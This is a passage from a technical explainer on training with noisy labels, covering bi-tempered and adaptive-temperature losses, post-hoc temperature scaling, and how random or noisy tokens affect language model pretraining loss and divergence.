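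But a proper loss also trains the model to reproduce the frequencies of noisy labels. With ten classes and 40% uniform noise, the bi-tempered loss is lowest when the model gives "cat" a probability of 60% for a cat image, as cross-entropy is. Any advantage over cross-entropy must therefore come from how the model trains on a finite dataset. In the 2017 version, each example's gradient includes a factor p^(t₂−t₁), where p is the probability the model gives the label. The 2019 version has nearly the same factor when the label is unlikely. With temperatures of 0.8 and 1.2, a label given a probability of 1% has about 16% of the gradient it would have if the two temperatures were equal.

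### Which errors each temperature handles

Amid and colleagues illustrated the two temperatures with a small network that separates points in a plane into two classes. They placed wrong labels far from the true boundary, close to it, or at random.

When the wrong labels were far from the boundary, limiting the loss was enough (t₁ = 0.2, with the ordinary softmax). The cross-entropy loss on such a point keeps growing with its distance from the boundary, so a few of these points can pull the boundary towards them. When the wrong labels were close to the boundary, the network trained with cross-entropy stretched the boundary to fit them. Limiting the loss would do little here, because these points never have a very large loss. Heavy tails helped (t₂ = 4, with the ordinary logarithm), since the network's probabilities stayed more even and it gained less by fitting each point. Random errors fall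 in both places, and the network needed both temperatures to recover the right boundary. The evidence is pictures of the boundaries, with no accuracy figures.

On larger datasets, they searched for the best pair of temperatures. The table gives accuracy on test images, whose labels they did not corrupt.

| Dataset (t₁, t₂) | Training labels corrupted | Cross-entropy | Bi-tempered |
|---|---|---|---|
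| MNIST (0.5, 4.0) | None | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| MNIST (0.5, 4.0) | 50% | 96.1% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (0.8, 1.2) | None | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (0.8, 1.2) | 20% | 66.4% | 70.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (0.8, 1.2) | 40% | 53.2% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (0.8, 1.2) | 50% | 53.0% | 57.8% |
| ImageNet (0.9, 1.05) | None | 76.3% | 76.7% |

The nine-point gain at 40% noise probably overstates the new loss's advantage. Cross-entropy lost ten points between 30% and 40% noise but almost nothing between 40% and 50%, which suggests that its run at 40% went unusually badly. A gain of four or five points is more typical of the CIFAR-100 results.

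The best temperatures move towards 1 as the number of classes grows, possibly because of the heavy tails. Every wrong class keeps a little probability, which adds up over 1,000 classes. At t₂ = 4, a model would need a logit gap of about 330 billion to give one of 1,000 classes 90% probability. At t₂ = 1.05 it needs a gap of 11.6, compared with 9.1 for the ordinary softmax. But temperatures so close to 1 also protect less against wrong labels. With the ImageNet settings, a label to which the model gives 1% probability still has about half its usual effect on training.

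The bi-tempered loss also delays memorisation without preventing it. In 500-epoch runs on noisy MNIST, test accuracy rose and then fell with both losses as the networks fitted the wrong labels, but it fell later and less with the bi-tempered loss. The accuracies in the table come from the point in each run that scored best on held-out data with the same label noise, so they include the benefit of early stopping.

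Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Adaptive Loss for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, avoid searching for the two temperatures by adjusting them during training. At each step, their method takes a trial step on a noisy batch, measures the resulting network's cross-entropy on a batch with clean labels, and changes the temperatures in the direction that reduces it. It then takes the real step. The method needs a small set of examples known to be correctly labeled, which a developer may not have. It also still uses the same temperatures for every example.

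### From a margin loss to a symmetric one

Zhu, Ying and Yang (2023), in *Label Distributionally Robust Losses for Multi-class Classification*, use temperature in its usual sense, as a number T that divides the logits. They derive it from a worst case. For an example with given label y, take the amount by which each class's logit exceeds that of the label, zₖ − z_y, and average these amounts with weights pₖ that add up to one. The loss uses the weights that make this average as large as possible, minus a penalty for uneven weights:

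L = max over p of Σₖ pₖ(zₖ − z_y + cₖ) − T · KL(p, uniform)

Here cₖ is a margin, equal to zero for the label and a constant c for every other class. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the weights pₖ from uniform, Σₖ pₖ ln(K pₖ). It is zero if all K classes have equal weight and ln K if one class has all the weight.

Setting the derivative with respect to each weight to zero, with the weights still adding up to one, gives

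pₖ ∝ exp((zₖ − z_y + cₖ)/T)

and substituting these weights back into the loss gives

L = T ln[(1/K) Σₖ exp((zₖ − z_y + cₖ)/T)]

At T = 1 and without a margin, this is cross-entropy minus the constant ln K. As T approaches zero, all the weight moves to the class with the largest excess, zₖ − z_y + cₖ, and the loss becomes the margin loss of support vector machines (an older kind of classifier). That loss is zero once the label's logit exceeds every other logit by c. As T goes to infinity, the weights become equal and the loss becomes the average excess. Without the margin, this average is the unhinged loss, which satisfies the condition of the symmetric-loss theorem.

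Without a margin, the gradient of these losses pushes the label's logit up in proportion to 1 − p_y, even when the label is wrong, where p_y is now the label's softmax probability at temperature T. For the photograph with logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fish, the push depends on the temperature as follows.

| Temperature | Push if the label is "cat" | Push if the label is "fish" |
|---|---|---|
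| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Infinite | 0.67 | 0.67 |

At low temperatures, nearly all the influence on training comes from labels that contradict the model's predictions. Raising the temperature makes the labels' influence more equal, but a wrong label never has less influence than the correct one, so a high temperature relies on most labels being correct. Mean absolute error and the bi-tempered loss, by contrast, can reduce the influence of an unlikely label almost to zero.

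In return, the model keeps learning about the less likely classes. Suppose annotators label a certain kind of picture "cat" 60% of the time, "dog" 30% and "fish" 10%. A model minimizes mean absolute error by giving cat a probability of 100%, which leaves dog and fish tied at zero. Zhu and colleagues prove that with three or more classes, no non-negative symmetric loss can guarantee both the best first choice and the best pair of choices. Their loss ranks all the classes correctly at every finite temperature above zero, given unlimited data and the same margin for all classes. At infinite temperature, their loss can become negative, so the impossibility result doesn't apply, but the model's logits must then be kept within a fixed limit.

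Without a margin, a fixed temperature doesn't change which predictions minimise the loss if the network can scale its logits freely. Apart from a constant, the loss at temperature T is T times the cross-entropy computed from the logits divided by T, so the network can multiply all its logits by T and make the same predictions as before. The temperature may still affect the speed of training.

Zhu and colleagues therefore normalise the logits by dividing them by their average absolute value. Doubling every logit then has no effect, so the model can't lower its loss simply by letting the logits grow, and the temperature limits how confident it can be. With 11 classes, the largest possible gap between normalised logits is 11, so no class can get a probability above about 23% at T = 10, while the limit at T = 1 is about 99.98%. The network can still memorise wrong labels, because this limit doesn't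 stop it from ranking a wrong label first.

### A temperature for each example

The adaptive version also takes the worst case over the temperature. To keep the temperature near a prior value T₀, it subtracts a second penalty, (α/2)(T − T₀)². The derivative of the loss with respect to T is then −KL(p, uniform) − α(T − T₀), and setting it to zero gives

T = T₀ − KL(p, uniform)/α

with a floor at zero. In training, the algorithm stores one temperature per example. Whenever an example comes up, it computes the weights p from the stored temperature, updates the temperature with this formula, and uses the new value in the gradient step. The extra computation is small. An epoch on CIFAR-100 took 31.9 seconds, compared with 31.5 for cross-entropy.

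Zhu and colleagues expected a model to be less sure about mislabelled examples. The weights for those examples would then be more even, so the formula would set a high temperature, making their loss close to the symmetric one. Clean examples would get a low temperature and the benefits of a margin loss.

They first tested this on points in a plane. After training a model on clean data from three classes, they added one correctly labelled point in a difficult position and one mislabelled point, then trained further. With T₀ = 10, the temperature ended at 8.4 for the mislabelled point and 0.001 for the correct one. The decision boundary also stayed closer to its correct position than it did with cross-entropy. On a set of 990 spoken vowels with artificial noise, mislabelled examples again had higher temperatures on average, although temperatures generally fell in both groups during training.

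### What the temperature responds to

These results suggest that the loss recognises wrong labels, but the formula gives it very little information about them. Without a margin, the weights are proportional to exp((zₖ − z_y)/T). The label's logit contributes the same factor, exp(−z_y/T), to every class, so it cancels out when the weights are made to add up to one. What remains is the model's ordinary softmax prediction at temperature T. The temperature therefore depends on how confident the model is, and not on whether it agrees with the label. (The proof that the adaptive loss ranks classes correctly relies on this, because it needs the same temperature for every possible label.)

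With T₀ = 1, setting α = 2 ln 3 keeps the temperature between 0.5 and 1. For the photograph with logits 2, 1 and 0, the first update then gives a temperature of 0.88, whether the label is "cat" or "fish".

Zhu and colleagues' main experiments did use a margin of 0.1, which gives the label a slight effect on the temperature. But for a confident prediction, the effect goes in the wrong direction, and the wrong label gets the lower temperature. The margin adds weight to every class except the label. If the label is "cat", this makes the weights more even, and the first update gives a temperature of 0.89. If the label is "fish", some of the extra weight goes to "cat", so the weights become less even and the update gives 0.87.

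The temperature can still indicate how noisy the labels are in a group of similar examples. With unlimited data and no margin, the best prediction at the adapted temperature again matches the label frequencies. In the example with ten classes and 40% uniform noise, the model gives "cat" a probability of 60%, and with α = 2 ln K/T₀ the temperature settles at 0.84 T₀. Without noise, it would approach 0.5 T₀. Noisier groups thus have higher temperatures, but all the cats in a group have the same temperature, whether their labels are right or wrong.

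That may also be why the two-dimensional experiment worked. A wrong label there lies among correct ones that conflict with it, which makes the model unsure about that spot. But a model can also be unsure about a correctly labelled photograph of a rare breed, and the loss would treat that label as suspect too.

The method does worst where the model confidently contradicts a wrong label. The model's confidence lowers the temperature, which increases the label's relative influence. With the logits 2, 1 and 0, the push from "fish" is 2.7 times the push from "cat" at T = 1 and 7.4 times at T = 0.5. Adapting the temperature therefore makes the model less robust to the errors that should be easiest to resist, such as an obvious cat labelled "fish".

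Once the network has fitted a wrong label, the loss treats it the same as a correct one. If the model gives one of ten classes a probability of 99.9%, the temperature is about 0.50 T₀, whichever class it is and whether or not the label is right. The stored temperature reflects only the model's confidence, whereas early-learning regularisation keeps a record of what the model predicted before it memorised the error. The low temperature does weaken the remaining push towards a fitted label, so further training raises the model's confidence less, but it doesn't correct the prediction.

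The effect of adaptation also depends on the range of temperatures. In the plane, α was 0.05 and the temperature could fall to zero. In the larger experiments, α was 2 ln K/T₀, which kept every temperature between T₀/2 and T₀. At T₀ = 10, adaptation can then do little, because moving from T = 10 to T = 5 only raises the ratio between the two pushes from 1.1 to 1.2. The difference between 8.4 and 0.001 couldn't have occurred in those experiments.

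### A comparison of fifteen losses

Zhu and colleagues compared 15 losses on seven datasets, each with its original labels and with six kinds of artificial noise. In every setting, they ranked the losses by how often the correct class was among the model's top k predictions, for k from 1 to 5. The table shows some of the average ranks. A loss that always came first would have an average rank of 1.

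| Loss | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Adaptive temperature | 2.33 |
| Fixed temperature | 2.74 |
| Cross-entropy | 4.47 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 4.65 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 5.67 |
| Mean absolute error | 14.49 |

About four fifths of the improvement over cross-entropy came without adapting the temperature to each example. On CIFAR-100, fixed and adaptive versions with the same starting temperature never differed by more than 0.8 points of validation accuracy. Of the three temperatures tried on that dataset (0.1, 1 and 10), 10 makes the loss closest to symmetric, but it was never the best, even with 90% noise.

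Ranks hide how large the differences are, and the accuracies behind them vary a great deal.

| Dataset and noise | Adaptive | Fixed | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| News20, original labels | 91.6% | 92.3% | 62.0% |
| News20, 60% uniform | 77.9% | 78.1% | 14.5% |
| CIFAR-100, original labels | 60.6% | 60.5% | 59.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 60% uniform | 36.0% | 36.3% | 32.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 60% uniform | 23.7% | 23.4% | 14.5% |
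| Tiny-ImageNet, 30% class-dependent | 38.1% | 37.4% | 41.5% |

(News20 contains newsgroup posts on 20 topics, and Tiny-ImageNet small photographs in 200 classes.)

The largest gap in the table among the runs without added noise is 30 points, on News20. The logit normalisation is a more likely cause than tolerance to noise, which can hardly explain the gap, since Zhu and colleagues introduced the normalisation specifically for their two losses. All the networks had a fairly strong penalty on large weights. Such a penalty shrinks ordinary logits and can stop a small network from fitting even correct labels, but it can't shrink normalised logits in the same way. Separating the effect of the normalisation from that of the losses themselves would require running cross-entropy with normalised logits too.

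The settings also seem to have hurt other losses. Normalised cross-entropy combined with mean absolute error reached about 68% accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 in two other papers, but essentially the same combination reached 13.5% in this comparison. The image networks trained for only 30 epochs, which puts losses that start slowly at a disadvantage. The ranking is therefore stronger evidence that normalised logits with a well-chosen temperature train quickly under these settings than that the other losses tolerate noise less well.

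On the photographs, cross-entropy was more competitive, but the new losses still clearly helped under heavy uniform noise. Results were mixed under class-dependent noise, and cross-entropy outperformed the new losses on Tiny-ImageNet when 30% of labels had this kind of noise.

The comparison doesn't test long training either. In every run, Zhu and colleagues kept the model that scored best on held-out data with the same noise, which would usually exclude the late phase when a network memorises errors. They measured only whether the correct class was among the model's top few choices, so the results don't show whether its probabilities were accurate.

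The experiment on natural errors used 50 classes from WebVision for training and the matching ImageNet validation images for testing. With the same training setup as an earlier paper, the adaptive loss scored 70.80% and the fixed-temperature loss 70.64%. The best competing loss, which is based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence and lies between cross-entropy and mean absolute error, had scored 70.36% in that earlier paper. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the adaptive loss led it by 11 images out of 2,500 and led the fixed-temperature loss by four. Chance alone could easily produce differences of this size, so the result is best read as a tie.

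Setting a temperature for each example is still a reasonable idea, and TempNet, a small network that predicts a temperature for each input, applies it to language models. But the evidence from image and text classification suggests that most of the benefit comes from using a temperature with normalised logits, rather than from varying it between examples.

### Temperature scaling after training

A developer can also keep the loss unchanged and fit a temperature on held-out labels after training. This can reduce overconfidence, but it doesn't change the network's top predicted class for any example, even where memorised errors have made that prediction wrong. A temperature in the loss affects what the network learns, so it can in principle change those predictions.

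The same limit applies when each example gets its own temperature after training. In *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2026) choose each temperature from the gap between the two highest logits, which narrows down the temperature a prediction needs. With ten classes and a gap of 4, for example, the temperature that brings the confidence to 80% lies between about 1.1 and 2.9, whatever the other logits are. They also found that fitting temperatures by log loss, the usual practice, can make calibration worse. In one ImageNet experiment, the log loss fell through all 80 epochs of fitting, but the calibration error began to rise after epoch 30. They therefore fit the temperatures with a smoothed measure of calibration error, which can work with as few as 50 held-out examples.

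Either way, the held-out labels have to be right. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, a thesis mainly about medical images, reports that label noise disrupts calibration more than it disrupts training. Uniform noise shows why this is plausible. Suppose a network correctly classifies 90% of new photographs in ten classes, and 40% of the held-out labels are wrong. The correct label is still the most common one for each class, so the network can learn to predict the correct class from such data. But its predictions match 54% of the held-out labels, so temperature scaling will pull its average confidence towards 54% when it should be 90%.

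If the noise is uniform and the developer knows its rate η, the true accuracy A follows from the measured agreement M:

A = (M − η/(K−1)) / (1 − ηK/(K−1))

This recovers the 90% in the example. Penso's Noisy Temperature Scaling uses the same general idea, combining the noisy held-out labels with an estimated model of the noise to reconstruct what the confidence should be. The result depends heavily on that estimate. In the example, estimating the noise rate at 30% would give an accuracy of 77%, while estimating it at 45% would give 99%.

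Class-dependent errors are harder still, because they can make a wrong prediction look right. Suppose 60% of the memos in the held-out set have the label "letter", and the network classifies every memo as a letter. Its predictions match 60% of those labels, so 60% looks like the right confidence for these pages, although the network is wrong about all of them. A developer who knew the true error rates could discover this and raise the temperature, but even an extremely high temperature would only bring the 16 categories close to equal probability, with "letter" still slightly ahead.

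## What noisy text does to a large pretraining run

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Each position in the text is a classification problem, where the input is the text so far, or context, and the given label is the token that follows. The loss is the same cross-entropy that image classifiers use, with one class for each of the 50,000 to 200,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Nobody checks these labels, and web text includes pages that software decoded with the wrong character set, neglected sites full of gibberish, and hash codes that no reader could predict.

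### When the label is the next token

A clear photograph of a cat has one right label, but "She opened the" has many right continuations. The true label of a context is therefore a distribution over the tokens that a competent writer might use next, and noise is any token that doesn't come from that distribution. The smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, has a loss of about 2.9 nats per token when trained on fairly clean web text. A model that gave equal probability to 18 possible tokens would have about the same loss. A token with a low probability may be an error, or it may be a legitimate surname, date or joke.

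A false statement in fluent prose isn't noise in this sense. If many people write that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that gives "Sydney" a substantial probability is predicting the text correctly. Researchers who inject noise into pretraining data mostly use random tokens, so we can't infer much about fluent falsehoods from their results.

Suppose a share e of the labels are random tokens. As with uniform noise in image labels, the best prediction is then a mixture of the true distribution, with weight 1 − e, and a uniform one, with weight e. The uniform part is spread over 50,000 tokens, so it adds almost nothing to the probability of any plausible word. Each plausible word is left with about 1 − e times its true probability, so the loss on clean text rises by about −ln(1 − e).

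Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, ran almost exactly this experiment. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters, replacing up to half of the target tokens with random ones and lengthening training so that every model saw the same number of correct tokens. With half of the targets corrupted, the loss on clean test text rose by 0.72 nats, from 2.87 to 3.59, close to the rise of ln 2, or 0.69, that the formula predicts. Nearly all of the increase is thus due to the underconfidence that uniform noise causes in any classifier with unlimited data. The model gives each plausible word about half the probability it otherwise would, but it has learned the language about as well as before.

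Peng and Jin rightly call this resilience remarkable, but it depends on the errors being random. In a separate experiment, they trained translation and summarisation models on targets containing errors that the same model had made early in its training. At a 50% error rate, the loss rose by 31.5% for translation and 17.9% for summarisation. They attribute the difference to the longer inputs in summarisation, which give the model more information. That may be right, but the two tasks differ in many other ways.

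### One pass or many

Memorising a wrong label lowers a model's training loss only if the same example appears again, and large language models train on much of their pretraining text only once or a few times. On a first pass, a step towards a wrong token may link that token to some odd feature of the context, but the feature doesn't recur, so the link doesn't reduce later loss. Training also discourages overconfidence. If 5% of tokens are unpredictable junk, a model that is nearly certain of every next token has a high loss on one token in twenty, so the gap between logits stops growing at a finite size.

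Wrong labels still produce large gradients in a large pretraining run, but the rest of the mechanism does not carry over. These gradients stand out less than in image classification because many correct tokens are improbable too. A correct token with the average loss of 2.9 nats has a probability of about 5.5%, and the gradient on its logit has a magnitude of 0.94, compared with 1.00 for a random token. But the model never learns to predict the random tokens, so their gradients never shrink, and they contribute to every batch.

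Noisy text affects the stability of training more than what the model ultimately learns. Peng and Jin found that training with their usual batch size failed to converge when a third or more of the targets were random. They had to double the batch size when one third were random and multiply it by twelve when half were. Larger batches help because gradients from correct examples point in similar directions (an average cosine similarity of 0.52 at the start of training), while those from corrupted examples are unrelated to one another and partly cancel out. With half the data corrupted, increasing the batch from four examples to eight raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 3.0 to 3.8.

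When data repeat, memorising wrong tokens starts to lower the training loss, but whether a model can memorise them depends on how much there is to memorise. The small models that Du and colleagues trained on addition had only about 2,000 wrong answers to memorise, and they memorised nearly all of them.

Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) found a different outcome in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on OpenWebText, which contains 8 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit, after adding random tokens that made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the total. Each run processed about 197 billion tokens, or 20 to 25 passes over the data. The models' loss on the random text fell only very slowly, and their loss on clean text kept falling to the end of training, even with 20% noise. The models showed no sign of the late decline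 in performance that occurs when image networks fit wrong labels.

By a rough count, this model is far too small to memorise every random token, however many passes it makes. At 5% noise, the data contain about 420 million random tokens. Each carries almost 16 bits of information, so memorising them all would take about 6.6 billion bits. The model's parameters, at 32 bits each, hold only 4 billion. The count would be different for a much larger model, or for one page of gibberish copied across thousands of websites, since that page contains little information and the model sees it very often. Ru and colleagues didn't vary the number of passes separately from the length of training, so their results don't show how much harm repetition adds.

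### Why blocks of random text do so little harm

Ru and colleagues found that 5% noise in the training data raised the loss on clean text by only 0.2%, and 20% noise by about 1%, or 0.03 nats. If the models had lowered the probability of every plausible word by a fifth, as the formula for scattered noise suggests, the loss would have risen by 0.22 nats.

They placed the noise differently from Peng and Jin. They generated long stretches of random tokens and attached them to the end of the training set, so nearly every 1,024-token training sequence was either all text or all noise. A model can distinguish the two after a few tokens. It can then predict noise only after noise, so the noise needn't affect its predictions on clean text.

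Their theoretical argument makes this precise. Write the training data as a mixture with a share α of noise:

P_mixed = α · P_noise + (1 − α) · P_clean

Assume that the two parts have disjoint supports, meaning that no context from the clean text ever occurs in the noise, or the reverse. For any clean context, the distribution of the next token in the mixture is then the same as in the clean text alone, and the total loss splits into two separate terms:

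L_mixed = α · L_noise + (1 − α) · L_clean

A model with unlimited capacity could minimise each term without giving up anything on the other. A real model has to share its parameters between them. Ru and colleagues describe the trade-off by converting average losses into probabilities, p_c = exp(−L_clean) and p_n = exp(−L_noise), for a model trained only on clean text. Suppose that fitting the noise lowers p_c by ε and raises p_n by ε/k. They prove that such a shift can't lower the total loss as long as

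α ≤ k · p_n / (p_c + k · p_n)

Random text makes k large, because no amount of effort can raise the average probability of a random token much above 1 in 50,000. So fitting the noise takes a lot of effort for very little gain.

They tested this argument by replacing the uniform noise with tokens whose IDs followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 500. This noise covers far fewer tokens, and the lowest possible loss on it is about 7.6 nats instead of 10.8. Because a model can learn it more easily, it should raise the loss on clean text less than uniform noise does, and the experiment confirmed this.

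The proposition has limits, some of which Ru and colleagues acknowledge. It compares the best possible models and doesn't cover whether or how training reaches them. Ru and colleagues also have to estimate k from trained models, so the argument is better for explaining a small effect than for predicting one. The most important limit is the assumption about contexts, which is nearly true for whole pages of gibberish but fails for a misspelling, a scanning error or a wrong word in the middle of a paragraph. In those cases, a noisy token follows a clean context, and the clean tokens after it follow a noisy context.

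In a later experiment that falls between the two cases, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026, *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*) replaced 10% of OpenWebText with random tokens in stretches of 32. A model has to assign some probability to a random stretch starting next, but it can detect the stretch once inside it. The table compares the measured damage with −ln(1 − e), the loss added by discounting every word by the overall noise rate e.

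| Experiment | Noise | −ln(1 − e), in nats | Measured rise in clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and Jin | 50%, scattered targets | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Ru and colleagues | 20%, long blocks | 0.22 | about 0.03 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 10%, stretches of 32 tokens | 0.11 | 0.025 to 0.028 |
| Ru and colleagues | 5%, long blocks | 0.05 | about 0.006 |

These experiments differ in model and training length, but they show fairly clearly that the damage depends less on the amount of noise than on whether the model can recognise the noise from context.

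### Effects that the loss on clean text misses

A language model's loss is only a stand-in for how useful the model is, so Ru and colleagues froze their models and trained small classifiers on the internal features, for three sentiment tasks and one that sorts newsgroup posts by topic. Random noise made no measurable difference to average accuracy with a linear classifier, which was 71.2% for the model without noise, 71.3% with 1% noise, 71.1% with 5% and 71.3% with 20%.

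The bell-curve noise raised the loss on clean text less than uniform noise did, but it lowered average accuracy to 69.8%. With a slightly larger classifier in place of the linear one, accuracy was 71.1%, level with the clean model. So the information was probably still in the features, but in a form that a linear classifier couldn't use as well. Ru and colleagues conclude that random noise may harm later tasks even when the loss hardly changes. Their results support this for one artificial kind of noise and one kind of classifier. As a fix, they propose training the classifier to have similar gradients on slightly perturbed features. This raised accuracy by about as much for the clean model as for the noisy ones, so it seems to be a general improvement rather than a remedy for noise.

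Evidence from images is more worrying. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) pretrained image networks after corrupting 0% to 30% of the labels. For some runs they gave ImageNet photographs random wrong classes, and for others they swapped captions within a set of 15 million web photographs. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on top of it for new tasks.

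When the new task's training and test images came from the same source, 5% or 10% noise in pretraining slightly improved accuracy, and more noise reduced it. When the images came from different sources (for example, photographs for training and sketches for testing), any noise reduced accuracy, and more noise reduced it further. A developer who tested only on images from the training source could conclude that a little noise was good for the model.

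Chen and colleagues looked for an explanation in the singular values of the features, which measure how much the features vary along each of their main directions. Noise spread the variation over more directions. They argue that this helps at first because a richer set of features makes familiar classes easier to separate, but that it also weakens the dominant directions, which carry over best to unfamiliar images. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation across noise levels. *Impact of Noisy Supervision in Foundation Model Learning* (2024), a longer study by the same group, extends the experiments to larger models and other kinds of noise, and again reports both helpful and harmful effects.

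The result may not carry over to text. Image networks usually repeat their training data many times and can memorise individual labels, which most language models can't do with most of their data. The one comparable test on text, by Ru and colleagues, found the opposite result. On arXiv and Wikipedia articles, which differ from the training text, the models trained with random noise had slightly lower loss than the clean one.

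### Noise that makes training diverge

The noisy runs described so far finished, but large pretraining runs sometimes diverge, meaning the loss shoots up and doesn't come back down. Engineers have long suspected bad data as one cause. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, tested this directly on models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters.

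Researchers took clean documents from the data mixture for Meta's Llama 4 and added random tokens, either between the existing tokens or in place of some of them. Whether a run diverges is partly luck. Of four runs with 15% noise that differed only in their random seed, two diverged. The researchers therefore repeated each setting with 20 seeds and counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 nats above its earlier minimum for at least 600 consecutive steps. Without noise, none of the 20 runs diverged at any model size.

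At 55% noise in a model with 540 million parameters, training diverged much more often when the noise was random tokens from a small set than when it was drawn from the whole vocabulary of 200,000. The worst set had five tokens. The choice of those five hardly mattered, even when Zhang and colleagues compared very common tokens with ones that never occur in the clean text. Real noise often has a small vocabulary too (a hash code, for instance, consists of digits and a few letters). Inserting noise between tokens was also worse than overwriting them.

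They then varied the models' depth and width, using five inserted tokens. Divergence was more common with more noise and in larger models, and the number of layers mattered far more than their width. A model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters diverged in three of 20 runs (15%) at only 5% noise. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%, but even 3% would be an unwelcome risk for a developer about to spend millions of dollars on one run. The 540-million-parameter model, with 10 layers, never diverged at 30% noise and always did at 70%.

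This failure shows up in the attention logits, the scores that determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. A model computes these scores by multiplying two lists of numbers, a query for the current token and a key for the earlier one. If a score gets too large, the softmax puts almost all the weight on a single token and training becomes unstable. In the noisy runs, the scores grew because the numbers in the queries and keys grew. The failure has little to do with memorising wrong labels, since training took less than one pass over the data.

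A learning rate (step size) that is too high also raises attention logits, but to a different level. Zhang and colleagues found that at step 1,000, the largest attention logit in settings at risk of divergence had passed about 1,800 when the cause was noise and about 4,000 when it was the learning rate. These thresholds held across the model sizes they checked. An engineer whose run diverges with a maximum between the two thresholds should therefore suspect the data first. The exact numbers probably depend on the training schedule, because an earlier study that measured at step 2,000 put the threshold for high learning rates at 10,000.

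The most effective fix short of cleaning the data was QK-layernorm, which rescales the queries and keys to a standard size before the model multiplies them. In the 540-million-parameter model, it prevented every divergence, even at 70% noise, where all 20 runs had diverged without it. Even among runs that didn't diverge, though, the loss on clean tokens was lowest with clean training data and rose steadily as the noise increased.

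These results seem to contradict Ru and colleagues, who saw no instability at 20% noise. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the vocabulary of the noise, which covered every token in the earlier study. Other differences could also have kept the earlier runs stable. Ru and colleagues put the noise in separate blocks rather than inside documents. Most of their models had only 124 million parameters and 12 layers, and Zhang and colleagues' smaller models were stable at 20% even with the most harmful noise. Ru and colleagues also trained a deeper model, the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, with 5% noise, and it stayed stable. But they ran it only once, and even the 35-layer model with the most harmful noise had an 85% chance of staying stable in a single run.

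The theory is also consistent with the divergences, because the disjoint-support argument concerns the lowest loss a model could reach on noisy data, and a diverging run never reaches that loss.

Zhang and colleagues don't establish why a small noise vocabulary is so harmful. One possibility is that it rewards the model for learning to recognise the noise. When the noise uses only five tokens, a model that recognises it can cut its loss on each noisy token from more than 12 nats, the loss from guessing uniformly over the whole vocabulary, to 1.6. The model has to use attention to locate the noise, and the pressure to do this well may drive up the attention logits. Recognising noise drawn from the whole vocabulary reduces the loss much less.

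### A synthetic warm-up before pretraining

One proposed remedy also involves attention to noise, but changes neither the data nor the loss. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) briefly train the language model on artificial sequences before pretraining it on noisy text as usual. The sequences come from 1,000 small recurrent neural networks, an older type of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running memory. These networks have random weights and are never trained. Their output looks like gibberish, but each token depends on earlier ones in a consistent way, so the language model has patterns to learn.

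A model with a billion parameters was warmed up on 65 million tokens of artificial sequences, then pretrained on C4, a cleaned collection of web text, with up to 15% of the sequences replaced by random tokens. The warm-up lowered the final loss by 0.10 to 0.15 nats across these noise levels. At 15% noise, the model matched the loss of an ordinary run with 49% fewer tokens of text. A smaller model gained almost nothing from a warm-up on random tokens or on sequences that copied only the short-range statistics of the artificial ones.

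The method also helps when the text is clean, so it is less clear that it has much to do with noise. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the warm-up cut perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 33% after clean pretraining, from 114 to 77, and by 41% with 15% noise, from 160 to 94. In a model with 160 million parameters, it lowered the loss by 0.026 nats on clean text and by 0.052 nats with half the sequences corrupted. The larger gains with noise make part of the benefit seem specific to noise, but much of it is a better starting point for learning from text in general. A better start also matters more in a short run, and the billion-parameter model was trained on only about 1.6 billion tokens of text, which is very little for its size.

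Guo and colleagues measured the share of corrupted tokens' attention that goes to earlier corrupted tokens. In ordinary models, this share rose during noisy pretraining. In the warmed-up models, it began higher but soon fell below the level in ordinary models and stayed there. They conclude that the warm-up steers training away from modelling the noise. The measurements fit that conclusion, but the experiment doesn't show which came first. A model that has learned the language better might attend less to noise for that reason alone. Some attention to noise is presumably useful, since a model has to recognise junk to keep it apart from ordinary text.

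### Noisy tokens as targets and as context

A wrong label on a photograph does its damage once, when the network trains on it. A wrong token in a text is first a target that the model learns to predict and then part of the context from which it learns to predict everything after it. Ordinary training always combines the two roles, and Yuan and colleagues found a way to separate them. They write the loss with one stream of tokens c for the context and another stream y for the targets:

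L = −Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ | c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)

In ordinary training, the two streams, y and c, are identical. They could measure the damage from each role by corrupting only y, only c or both, at the same positions and with the same replacement tokens, and recording the increase in loss on clean held-out text.

They compared two kinds of error at a rate of about 10%. In the sentence "The doctor gave her aspirin for the headache", a random replacement might turn "aspirin" into "trombone". For a predictable replacement, they used a small language model to rank possible next words from the preceding text, then picked a real word ranked 10th to 50th, which might be "flowers". A clean GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters had an average loss of 17.4 nats on the random replacements, 6.6 on the predictable ones and 4.0 on the original tokens.

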